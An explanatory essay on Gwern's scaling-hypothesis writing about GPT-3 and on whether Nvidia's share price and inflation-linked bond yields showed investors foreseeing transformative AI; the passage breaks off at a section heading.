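# Gwern's scaling hypothesis and whether markets foresee advanced AI

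## What did Gwern say about GPT-3, and who did he think was ignoring it?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. OpenAI, which built it, described it in a May 2020 paper that some readers saw as strong evidence that far more capable AI was coming soon. Investors could read the paper as easily as anyone else. Did share and bond prices reflect what it implied? The answer matters because some economists use market prices to judge when AI might transform the world. If investors missed good evidence in 2020, their failure to bet on such a transformation at some later date is weaker evidence against it.

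The scaling hypothesis is that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if they are large enough and trained on enough varied data. The efficient market hypothesis is that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using it. The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. Economists can read it from the yields of inflation-linked government bonds, and it should be high if investors expect AI to speed up growth soon.

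Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous researcher who publishes on his own website, did much to make the scaling hypothesis famous. He first wrote about GPT-3 in a newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and expanded the piece over the following months into an essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay hardly mentions investors, though people now often read it as showing that investors missed GPT-3.

### A much bigger model on the same curve

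OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many, but OpenAI kept largely the same 2018 design and the same training task of guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the Internet. Gwern admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that other companies' large models had made him suspect that the returns from making models larger were already diminishing, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. But the returns held up at GPT-3's size. Although nobody had designed it to do so, GPT-3 also gained the ability to translate, do arithmetic or unscramble anagrams from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

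In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, an August 2024 conversation, Gwern Branwen called GPT-3 "the crucial test" of scaling. He reasoned that a model a hundred times larger should be far better without any new ideas if scaling was real, and unimpressive if it was bogus. He thought GPT-3 was far better.

The numbers come from a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that predicts how a model's error falls as computing power, data or size grows. The one he used is:

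loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the computing used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. This means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 18%. With 1,000 times more computing, the loss falls to about 1.24 and the probability rises to about 29%. The loss falls steadily, but each tenfold increase in computing removes only about a tenth of it.

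Gwern also writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, which he puts at about 3.3, but he mixes up units. The 3.3 comes from a base-2 logarithm, while the formula uses natural logarithms, which put GPT-2's loss at about 2.3. The improvement was therefore closer to a quarter than a half. If anything, the correction strengthens his case, because another thousandfold increase in computing would then cut the loss by 28%, at least as large a fraction as in the step that produced GPT-3's new abilities.

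*The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that a lower loss means a more intelligent machine because a model learns the easy things first. It learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then some grammar, and each of these greatly reduces its error. What it still has to learn is rarer and harder. In Gwern's example, Janelle eats ice cream because "he", or "she", likes sweet things. A model that always picks the right pronoun beats one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any human reader would notice the mistake. To make the last small gains, a model has to keep track of facts and causes and reason about them.

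Gwern concedes that he had never found this convincing, because the method might have needed more text than exists or absurd amounts of computing. GPT-3 persuaded him that it needed neither. But the scaling law predicts only the loss, and he says he doesn't know which abilities the next drop would bring, or of anybody who does. A sceptic could argue from that gap alone. *larger language models may disappoint you*, which names Gwern among the people making this argument, predicted that bigger models would produce text that sounds more like abstract reasoning without being smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. Later models have far exceeded that forecast, but the scaling law could not have settled the question in 2020.

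In a footnote, Gwern guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error a human would. He had little evidence for this. He found no human score on the kind of text the formula describes, and for another benchmark he had only an unsourced figure from OpenAI. Assuming a human loss of 0.86, he solved the formula for the computing needed to match it and got about 2.2 million times GPT-3's. He introduced the calculation with the words "If we irresponsibly extrapolate", and the warning is justified, because the exponent is so small that a slight change in the assumed human loss greatly changes the answer. A loss of 0.9 would require roughly 860,000 times GPT-3's computing, and a loss of 0.8 about 10 million times.

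Dates derived from such a number are even less certain. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, the model would arrive in 2027. Gwern remarks that most people thought the trend had to break down soon, and that predictions like this one were a good reason to think so. He also estimates a date from cost. The training run would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, and if the price of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months, it would fall to about $1 billion in 2038. The two dates are eleven years apart, though they rest on the same curve and the same guess about humans, so even a reader who accepted everything in the essay would not have had a timeline precise enough to trade on.

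### Hardware that nobody was using

Gwern estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost about $5 million at list prices, excluding the research that led up to it. That was extravagant for machine learning but very little for a government or large company, and much of *The Scaling Hypothesis* emphasizes this difference. He thought that models with trillions of parameters would need budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. He estimated that scaling GPT-3 up a hundredfold would cost at most a hundredth of what the Manhattan Project did.

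From this he concluded that there was a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power already existed to train much stronger models, but nobody was using it for that. His best evidence is that GPT-3 needed only twice as much computation as the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind had used on AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. OpenAI estimated AlphaGo Zero's total at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. The weakest part of his case is his claim that the world's computers and science budgets could have produced GPT-3 decades earlier, for which he gives no calculation.

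To explain why the machines would stand idle, Gwern borrows from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1998 that owners of supercomputers would never lend them to AI researchers while more prestigious sciences wanted them. Moravec thought AI would have to wait until an ordinary laboratory could afford the computing power. Gwern thinks Moravec turned out to be right, since people usually date the deep learning revolution to AlexNet, an image classifier that a graduate student trained in 2012 on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each.

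He also uses the word "overhang" for two other things. The first is that training a network takes vastly more computing than running it, so whoever can train a powerful model can immediately run thousands of copies on the same machines. The second is that methods improve. In *May 2020 News* he noted OpenAI researchers' finding that reaching AlexNet's level took 44 times less computing than in 2012, which he read as a measure of how wastefully people had been using their hardware.

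### The laboratories

Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the staff, chips and budgets to overtake OpenAI. Gwern writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

Gwern thought Google Brain was too practical and short-term. It would dabble in very large models, mostly when it saw a chance to use them in a product such as Google Translate. He thought DeepMind was more ambitious but held what he calls the weak scaling hypothesis: general intelligence would require the right algorithms. Researchers would have to invent these piece by piece, roughly as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time, and could then scale up each piece. On that view, there was no hurry and no reason to commit everything to one simple network. He dismissed Tesla and Facebook's lab as uninterested and called the Chinese companies a question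 mark.

OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind. In Gwern's telling, it therefore made a startup's bet, acting as though it knew an important truth that its rivals did not believe. OpenAI had little to lose if the bet failed, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

It follows that he did not expect GPT-3 to change much. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would alter their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He named a test, too: whether organisations beyond the usual handful would start training models of this kind. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the paper, he checked. No model had come near GPT-3, and none had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was older than GPT-3. (He left out designs that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, since their headline sizes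 mislead.)

The check is fair evidence that nobody had rushed out a rival, but weak evidence of what the laboratories believed, because large training runs take months and Gwern could see only what they published. He inferred their thinking from their papers and the mood of machine-learning Twitter, and hedged his account with "as far as I can tell".

### Whom the essay accuses

Gwern criticized researchers more harshly than laboratories. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he wrote that academics had shown almost no interest in large models and a good deal of anger about them. Eminent people had explained throughout the 2010s why brute force could not work, and he knew of few who had since asked why they were wrong. He concluded that AI researchers' forecasts were worthless, because they would make the same reassuring public statements whether the scaling hypothesis was true or false. In a December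 2020 note, he added that almost none of them would say on the record what a model ten or a hundred times larger could do.

Years later, Branwen gave Patel a milder explanation. He said people had not read the earlier results on scaling, such as a 2017 paper from the Chinese company Baidu. They also believed that clever algorithms mattered more than computing power, partly because published papers leave out how much trial and error goes into a discovery. He had made the second mistake himself for years. He said he wrote the essay because it angered him to see people on Twitter dismiss GPT-3 for failing to set records on benchmarks.

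So Gwern was criticizing AI researchers and the laboratories that employ them. The essay contains no argument about share prices or bond yields, and his later remarks on investing are mostly about how hard it is to profit from a correct view of AI. Other people claimed that the market had missed something. *After GPT-3, is Nvidia undervalued?* suggested that the chipmaker's shares might be too cheap because so few people believed in neural networks.

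Extending Gwern's complaint to investors requires a further inference. If the specialists misread GPT-3, then investors, who know less, plausibly misread it too. This also makes the supposed mistake easier to forgive, since an investor who asked the experts in June 2020 would mostly have heard that the paper was a disappointment.

### What he got wrong

Gwern reviewed his predictions in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in May 2022. By then, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and Facebook was releasing one to the public. DeepMind and Google Brain, which he had earlier dismissed as not believing in scaling, were now prioritising it. He had been right about scaling but too pessimistic about his opponents, who changed their minds in less than two years. Even then, he thought most researchers remained uninterested or hostile. The review mentions finance only as a source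 of funds. He worried that venture capital was drying up and was glad that some startups had raised money in time.

He also predicted that the giants would be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he added an annotation calling this his "most important wrong prediction". In the original essay he had asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment, a shock like the Soviet satellite that set off the space race. The shock came with ChatGPT, which by his account panicked the giants into dropping their caution and led Google to merge its two laboratories. An editorial note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes" beside the old question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

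Gwern does not feel bad about failing to foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. ChatGPT was a somewhat improved model behind a more convenient web page, and he says nobody inside or outside OpenAI expected its popularity. An investor in 2020 who agreed with him about scaling would still have had to guess when the public would notice, and the essay did not help with that.

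## Did share prices miss the evidence in 2020?

The best case that share prices missed the evidence is Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI laboratories train their models on. Nvidia was worth $260 billion when the LessWrong forum post *After GPT-3, is Nvidia undervalued?* suggested that its shares might offer a "Bitcoin-sized" return. Chips were getting cheaper, AI budgets were growing and algorithms were becoming more efficient. According to the post, these trends and GPT-3's results made it likely that the 2020s would bring transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

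Spending on computing would then rise sharply, and Nvidia stood to gain most. Startups such as Groq, Graphcore and Cerebras had no product that was clearly better than Nvidia's chips, and tens of thousands of engineers had learned to use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. The post predicted that if Nvidia kept these advantages, it would probably have trillions of dollars in revenue within 10 to 15 years.

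Gwern's argument conflicts with the efficient market hypothesis. Gwern denies this on the grounds that very few people believed in neural networks, but the GPT-3 paper was public, so under that hypothesis the price should already have reflected it, however few people appreciated it. The post also compares Nvidia's value with the trillions that transformative AI might be worth, without estimating how likely Nvidia was to get them.

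### Price and profits

Anyone who followed the post's advice and held on did very well. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), a Chinese news flash, gives Nvidia's share price as $136.81 during trading on 4 December 2026, after a 9% fall that day. Nvidia's latest results show a profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter to 25 October. The table compares these figures with those from three earlier dates. The prices are adjusted for share splits, which have turned each 2020 share into 40. The price-earnings ratio is the company's market value divided by its annual profit, taken here as four times the latest quarter's.

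| Date | Share price | Market value | Quarterly revenue | Quarterly profit | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 (GPT-3 paper) | $8.50 | $209 billion | $3.1 billion | $0.92 billion | 57 |
| 29 November 2022 (day before ChatGPT) | $15.60 | $385 billion | $5.9 billion | $0.68 billion | 142 |
| 29 December 2023 | $49.50 | $1.22 trillion | $18.1 billion | $9.2 billion | 33 |
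| 4 December 2026 | $136.81 | $3.30 trillion | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion | 12.6 |

Nvidia's market value grew 15.8-fold between the first date and the last. Profit grew 71.2-fold, while the price-earnings ratio fell to 0.222 of its starting level:

71.2 × 0.222 ≈ 15.8

Profit growth more than explains the rise in Nvidia's share price, because investors now pay much less for each dollar of its profit than they did in 2020.

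The ratio of 142 in November 2022 is misleading because Nvidia had just had an unusually bad quarter. Using the previous four quarters' profit instead gives a ratio of about 63 at GPT-3's release, 65 just before ChatGPT and 65 at the end of 2023. The price roughly kept pace with profits that Nvidia had already reported, whereas investors who foresaw the boom would have paid a higher multiple before those profits arrived. But 63 times earnings was already a high price, so investors in 2020 expected fast growth, though far less than what Nvidia achieved.

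### Slow investors or new information?

Share prices may have taken more than two years to reflect public evidence. The GPT-3 paper showed what larger models could do, yet Nvidia's shares took off only in 2023, after ChatGPT. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have provided new information. GPT-3 had shown that the technology worked, but not that so many people would use a chatbot, or that large companies would respond by spending tens of billions of dollars on chips.

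The second reading explains the timing better. If OpenAI did not foresee ChatGPT's popularity, it is hard to blame shareholders for missing it. But investors were also slow to react after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, Nvidia forecast about $11 billion of revenue for the coming quarter, when analysts had expected about $7 billion, and its shares rose 24% in a day. Investors had not known about the new orders, but they had known about ChatGPT for almost six months and still badly underestimated how many chips Nvidia would sell.

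Nvidia's share price before ChatGPT is hard to interpret because the company was not mainly an AI business. In the spring of 2020 it earned more from video games than from data centres, which now bring in 93% of its revenue. Gamers and cryptocurrency miners then bought graphics cards in large numbers, and the shares reached about $33 in November 2021. By October 2022 that demand had collapsed, interest rates had risen and the price had fallen to about $11. An investor who was right about scaling and bought at the LessWrong post's figure of $260 billion, or about $10.60 a share, had gained almost nothing after more than two years.

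Hindsight also makes the mistake look larger than it was, as people discuss Nvidia because its shares did so well. The author deserves credit for naming the company in advance, but one successful tip does not show that investors in general misjudged AI. Showing that would require checking how all the shares that believers in scaling recommended in 2020 performed as a group.

Any test of market efficiency also tests a model of what the right price would have been, so a failed test can be blamed on either. This is called the joint hypothesis problem. Nvidia's shares have returned about 53% a year since GPT-3, far more than any normal reward for taking risk. A defender of the market therefore has to argue that Nvidia's success was improbable in 2020, and a single outcome cannot refute that.

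### What a buyer in 2020 had to get right

An example with invented probabilities shows how much room the defence has. Suppose that a buyer in 2020 gives a 60% chance that scaling continues to work. If it does, there is a 60% chance that laboratories will pay for much larger models. If they pay, there is a 50% chance that Nvidia keeps the profit rather than losing it to rivals or to customers who design their own chips. If all that happens, there is a 50% chance that it happens by the end of 2026. The chance that everything goes right is:

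0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09

A rise from $260 billion to $3.30 trillion is a 12.7-fold increase. Because the money arrives more than six years later, an investor who wants a return of 10% a year would value that outcome at about 7 times the 2020 price. A 9% chance of that outcome is worth about 63% of the price. The shares were a fair buy only if, after the same discounting, they would be worth an average of about 41% of the price in the cases where something went wrong.

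If each of the four probabilities is raised to 70%, the chance of success becomes 24%, which is worth about 1.7 times the share price even if the shares are worthless in every other case. A moderately optimistic buyer would therefore have thought Nvidia very cheap, while a slightly more cautious one would have thought it priced about right. The GPT-3 paper could not have settled which of them was reasonable, because it was mainly evidence about the first of the four probabilities.

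The example is generous to the buyer, too, since it assumes the size of the prize, which nobody knew in 2020.

### Gwern on investing

Gwern's writing about investing mostly concerns the later steps in this chain. His essay *Timing Technology* reviews forecasts that researchers at MIT's Media Lab made in the 1980s. He finds that the forecasts were remarkably accurate about what would happen but of little use to the researchers, because they were a few years too early or too late. Investors in Pets.com were likewise right that Americans would buy dog food online, but the shares still fell to about zero.

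He argues that even certainty about the outcome would not help an investor much, because "spotting a promising trend and a winning investment are two different things". Suppose an investor knew in 2000 that the founder of the most successful social network would be worth at least $10 billion by 2010. Facebook did not exist yet, and when it did, it stayed private for years while it beat its competitors. An investor who bought every listed company in the field could have lost money as the field grew. In 1909 there were 272 car companies. Three came to lead the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt.

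Gwern also doesn't accept the usual advice to "sell shovels in a gold rush", which is roughly the argument for buying Nvidia shares. Cisco, which made networking equipment, was investors' favourite supplier to the Internet boom and one of the best-performing shares ever until its peak in 2000.

Gwern has since applied the argument to AI. He compares investing on such forecasts to catching falling knives, because timing matters most and is usually impossible to get right. He points out that no index covered OpenAI. His favourite example is SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that committed fully to AI in 2018 and invested $140 billion in it. SoftBank had bought about $4 billion of Nvidia shares in 2017 and sold them in 2019, before most of their rise. ARK, an American fund manager specialising in new technology, sold its flagship fund's Nvidia shares in January 2023, shortly before they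 quadrupled.

According to a 2024 report that Gwern cites, three funds that promised to buy the whole AI sector had lost money that year, and the other AI funds had trailed the broad market. Many of these funds hold equal amounts of each share or cap their largest holdings. One AI and robotics fund had 0.8% of its money in Nvidia, while Nvidia made up more than 6% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An investor who wanted exposure to AI would have got more from the index.

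A reader objected that someone who expects the economy to double in a year can simply buy shares across the Nasdaq, an American exchange heavy with technology companies. The objection is fair, and buying those shares would have made money. The Nasdaq 100 index rose from about 9,400 when GPT-3 came out to 26,834 in late November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia adds $1.1 trillion in a single session, a stock market first* (2026). That is roughly 17% a year before dividends. But the index's gain was a small fraction of Nvidia's, and much of it might have come without AI.

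Gwern hardly discusses whether markets were wrong. In *Timing Technology* he considers a "wrongly pessimistic" market only as a hypothetical, and he relies on the efficient market hypothesis to argue that once a winning company has gone public, its shares are a normal investment. In his interview with Patel, he said he was living on less than $12,000 a year, from donations and from savings that he owed to some early Bitcoins, which he called luck. He claims that being right about a technology rarely pays, which could be true even if the market had badly underpriced AI in 2020.

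### Why shares are a poor guide to AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, usually given as a probability for each year. Inferring one from share prices is difficult even if investors are well informed. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports several reasons from Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia who prefers to look at interest rates. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading laboratories, were both private when he spoke, so no share price directly showed how investors valued them. Competition between them might also keep profits down, as it did for the taxi apps Uber and Lyft, and most of the benefit would then go to customers.

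Halperin's third reason is that AI which speeds up growth should also raise interest rates, and higher rates lower the present value of future profits. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $61 today at an interest rate of 5%, and $39 at 10%. If rates rose from 5% to 10%, AI would have to raise that profit by almost 60% to keep the share price the same. News that transformative AI is close could therefore raise or lower a company's share price.

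This argument applies better to the whole stock market than to chipmakers. Higher interest rates hurt nearly all shares, so an investor can cancel out much of their effect by comparing chip shares with the rest. Most large chipmakers are listed, and their shares tend to gain whenever people expect to need more computing. The relative price of chip shares therefore probably does contain information about AI, but that information is about profits. To estimate from it when advanced AI will arrive, an investor has to assume how much of the chip market Nvidia will keep, at what margin, and how much useful work its customers will get from each chip.

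Nvidia's current price shows how loose the connection is. An investor who wants a return of about 7.9% a year would pay 12.6 times earnings for a company whose profit never grows. Nvidia trades at that ratio, even though its profit has doubled in a year. Investors may expect AI spending to fall, rivals to take Nvidia's customers, or something else to go wrong. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, said of Nvidia, "They're so good that nobody believes it can continue," and added that traders sell its shares to raise money for other AI shares. On the first trading day after Huang declared that OpenAI's new model had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%.

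Some of the largest share price movements have nothing to do with AI progress. Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026) reports that Nvidia gained more than $950 billion in market value on the day after its board brought Huang back as chief executive. That is over three times what the company was worth when the LessWrong post appeared.

Share prices are even harder to interpret when the risk is extinction. Halperin suggests that existential risk might push shares down as investors move into government bonds and gold. That makes sense for a disaster that leaves bondholders alive, but if AI kills everyone, bonds and gold are worth no more than shares. Investors have little reason to trade on that possibility, because nobody could collect on a correct bet against humanity's survival. A high share price is therefore no evidence that they consider AI safe.

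### Forecasters were too slow as well

Like investors, most forecasters underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

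The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasters did better in other assessments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. AI progress seems to have become harder to predict in 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), its author's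 mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could handle already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

Forecasters missed by less on revenue, which is the closest of their forecasts to what investors try to price. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that it had already reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so people who badly misjudged the technology have so far been roughly right about the economy as a whole. So there is no sign that investors in 2020 ignored a better forecast that most experts had agreed on.

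## How could interest rates show when investors expect transformative AI?

An inflation-linked government bond avoids the main difficulty with shares, because it pays a fixed amount of purchasing power on a fixed date, whichever company wins the AI race. Its price therefore depends mostly on how much people value money on that date compared with money today. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that the prospect of transformative AI would raise real interest rates whether people expected it to make them rich or to kill them. In both cases people would have less reason to save, so there would be less money to lend and borrowers would have to pay more for it.

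But long-term real rates were low. The paper concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI for decades or were making an enormous mistake.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish later turned the post into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which dropped the post's model of AI timelines, added survey evidence from 89 countries and discussed several cases in which the argument fails. A June 2026 version keeps the main claim, and the economists Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) summarise that version in a footnote. That version's appendix also covers models in which investors expect faster growth and real rates stay flat or fall, as Andrews and Farboodi point out in a July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025).

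### The Ramsey rule

The argument rests on a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, out of impatience or because they may not live to see it. σ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

Suppose someone spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $65,000 next year, a rise of 30%. If σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who spends twice as much. A dollar next year is therefore worth 50/65, or about 77 cents, to her now, and she will lend a dollar only if she gets back at least $1.30. With ρ at 1%, she wants about $1.31. This matches the rule, which gives 1% + 30% = 31%. With ordinary growth of 2%, the rule gives 3%. The real rates in the paper's data never went above 5%.

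The risk of extinction raises interest rates through ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out within a year, and that incomes otherwise stay the same. Someone who borrows $10 for a year at no interest then expects to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%, when the expected repayment equals the $10 borrowed.

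### Adding uncertainty about AI

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. For a more realistic case, Chow and colleagues used a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. They smoothed her forecast into a yearly chance of transformative AI of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052.

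In the model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with human values, and everyone dies. Otherwise the economy grows by 30% a year from then on. The interest rate is the rate at which a saver, averaging over all these futures, is indifferent between spending a dollar now and lending it. Futures in which people are poorer count for more in the average, because an extra dollar is worth more to them.

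Without any chance of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. With Cotra's probabilities, it gives 5.9%.

Three points may seem a small rise for a forecast in which transformative AI is more likely than not, but there is a simple reason for it. Cotra's probabilities leave a 37% chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2052. Those are nearly the only futures in which a saver would care about the bond's payment, since in most of the others he is either dead or vastly richer. Even if the payment were worthless in every other future, the bond would keep 37% of its value. Over 30 years that works out as:

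0.37^(−1/30) ≈ 1.034

So the saver would want an annual interest rate only about 3.4 percentage points higher. This is also why AI alignment hardly affects the rate, which rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance of misalignment goes from 0% to 100%.

Shorter timelines matter far more:

| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8% |
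| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 | 3.9% |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.1 | 5.9% |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 | 9.3% |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 | 15.8% |

The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Rates in other countries had been even lower. In autumn 2021, for example, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%.

A rate of 1.6% is very hard to reconcile with even odds of transformative AI by 2032, but it is much weaker evidence against longer timelines. Even without AI, the model predicts a rate 1.2 points too high, and a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add less than that. Chow and colleagues reply that the model is too simple to get the level right because it leaves out, for example, people's habit of saving against bad luck. They prefer to look at the difference that AI makes. But nobody can observe what the rate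 would have been if investors had never heard of AI, and other things also move it considerably. It rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

### Have real rates predicted growth?

If the Ramsey rule describes real markets, high real rates should come before fast growth. Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues blame the way economists measured real rates. Economists subtracted an estimate of expected inflation, usually based on past inflation, from an ordinary interest rate. In September 2023, that method would have put expected inflation at 3.7%, the past year's rate, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

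Inflation-linked bonds avoid the problem, but they are fairly new. The authors had data for Britain from 1985, Canada from 1991, Australia from 1995 and the United States from 1999. They compared the real rate at the end of each year with economic growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years (only 10 for Australia and Canada). Higher rates were followed by faster growth. The pattern implied that the American economy would grow by 2.6% a year in the decade after 2022, though the authors advise against taking this literally.

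Their graphs contain less evidence than the number of points suggests, because the periods overlap. The ten years after 2000 and the ten years after 2001, for example, share nine years. Without overlaps, the data contain about ten separate decades across the four countries, whose economies tend to rise and fall together. At the 20-year horizon there are only two separate periods, one British and one American. The post also compares interest rates with growth, neither adjusted for inflation, in 39 countries, with data going back as far as 1954. The relationship is again positive, but the authors consider this much weaker evidence because inflation affects both interest rates and growth.

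The paper has better evidence from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, who regularly gave their ten-year expectations for growth and inflation. When they expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates were between 0.2 and 1 point higher, with an average of 0.53. At that average, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by about 15 points, compared with 28 under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1. That would still be a very large rise, though forecasters in none of these countries expected growth anywhere near 30%. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

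None of this proves that expected growth causes higher rates. The November 2023 version of the paper included a plan to test this using announcements of new patents, but no results from that test.

### Do people who expect to die save less?

No market data cover a measurable change in the risk of human extinction, so the evidence comes from individuals. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment reached some areas before others, and people who could expect to live longer as a result saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, researchers gave accurate figures to people who underestimated their life expectancy, who then invested more in farming and livestock. In a study of Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

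These studies support the first step of the argument, that people who expect to die sooner invest less in their future, but they don't show that interest rates would rise. Someone with a fatal disease may save for her children, but she would have no reason to if she expected them to die with her.

Cold War evidence might have come closer to the real question, but Chow and colleagues describe it inconsistently. They write in the post that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but in the paper that greater fear of war went with higher saving in the United States and lower saving in a comparison of 19 rich countries.

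### If only a few people gain

Interest rates might not rise if AI made a small group very rich and left everyone else where they were or worse off, because most people would go on saving. Chow and colleagues answer that wealthy investors have more influence on asset prices, so the few who expect to gain would still push rates up. They also doubt that an economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

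The problem with this answer is that wealthy investors don't necessarily set the price of safe bonds. In some of the models discussed in the paper, people cannot insure themselves against losing income, and the interest rate depends on whoever most wants to save, who could easily be a worker who expects AI to take her job.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which AI lowers interest rates. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces his abstract. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, and the extra return investors get for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, so the people who set the price of safe bonds may consume less even though the economy as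 a whole consumes more. If Maresca is right, interest rates could be low even when investors fully expect transformative AI.

### If AI makes the future riskier

Extinction gives people a reason to save less, but a disaster that they survive gives them a reason to save more, because they will need the money. A fuller version of the Ramsey rule allows for this. If V is the variance of growth, and growth follows a standard bell-shaped pattern, the rate is:

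r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V

Greater uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate. Bad outcomes also affect the rate more than good ones of the same size. With σ at 1, a 10% chance that consumption falls by 19% cancels the effect of a 10% chance that it rises by 30%.

Chow and colleagues accept that rates could fall for this reason. But if AI makes people richer in some futures and poorer in none, the rate must rise, however uncertain the timing. The objection therefore holds only if there is a serious chance that people survive but are worse off. In the mild case the post tests, a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053, Cotra's timelines still raise the rate by 2.1 percentage points. The post does not test mass unemployment or a war over AI, either of which could increase saving much more.

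### If people who expect doom don't spend

A losing card player does best to assume that the next cards will be good, because otherwise her choices make no difference. Someone who fears extinction might likewise plan only for futures in which humanity survives. He would also avoid debts that could ruin him if he were wrong about extinction.

The argument for higher rates requires only that people save a little less, not that they borrow recklessly. Someone who ignores the chance of extinction gives up what he could certainly enjoy now for something he may never get. The Malawian studies suggest that people do take such odds into account, but there is no direct evidence about how they respond to a threat to everyone.

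How much this objection matters depends on what investors expect. With Cotra's timelines and a 15% chance of misalignment, the 30-year rate would still be roughly 5.5% if everyone ignored extinction, because most of the rise comes from expected growth. If investors were sure that AI would kill everyone but planned as if it would not, the rate would stay at 2.8%. Low rates are therefore stronger evidence against investors expecting an AI boom than against their expecting a catastrophe.

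### If growth brings new things to buy

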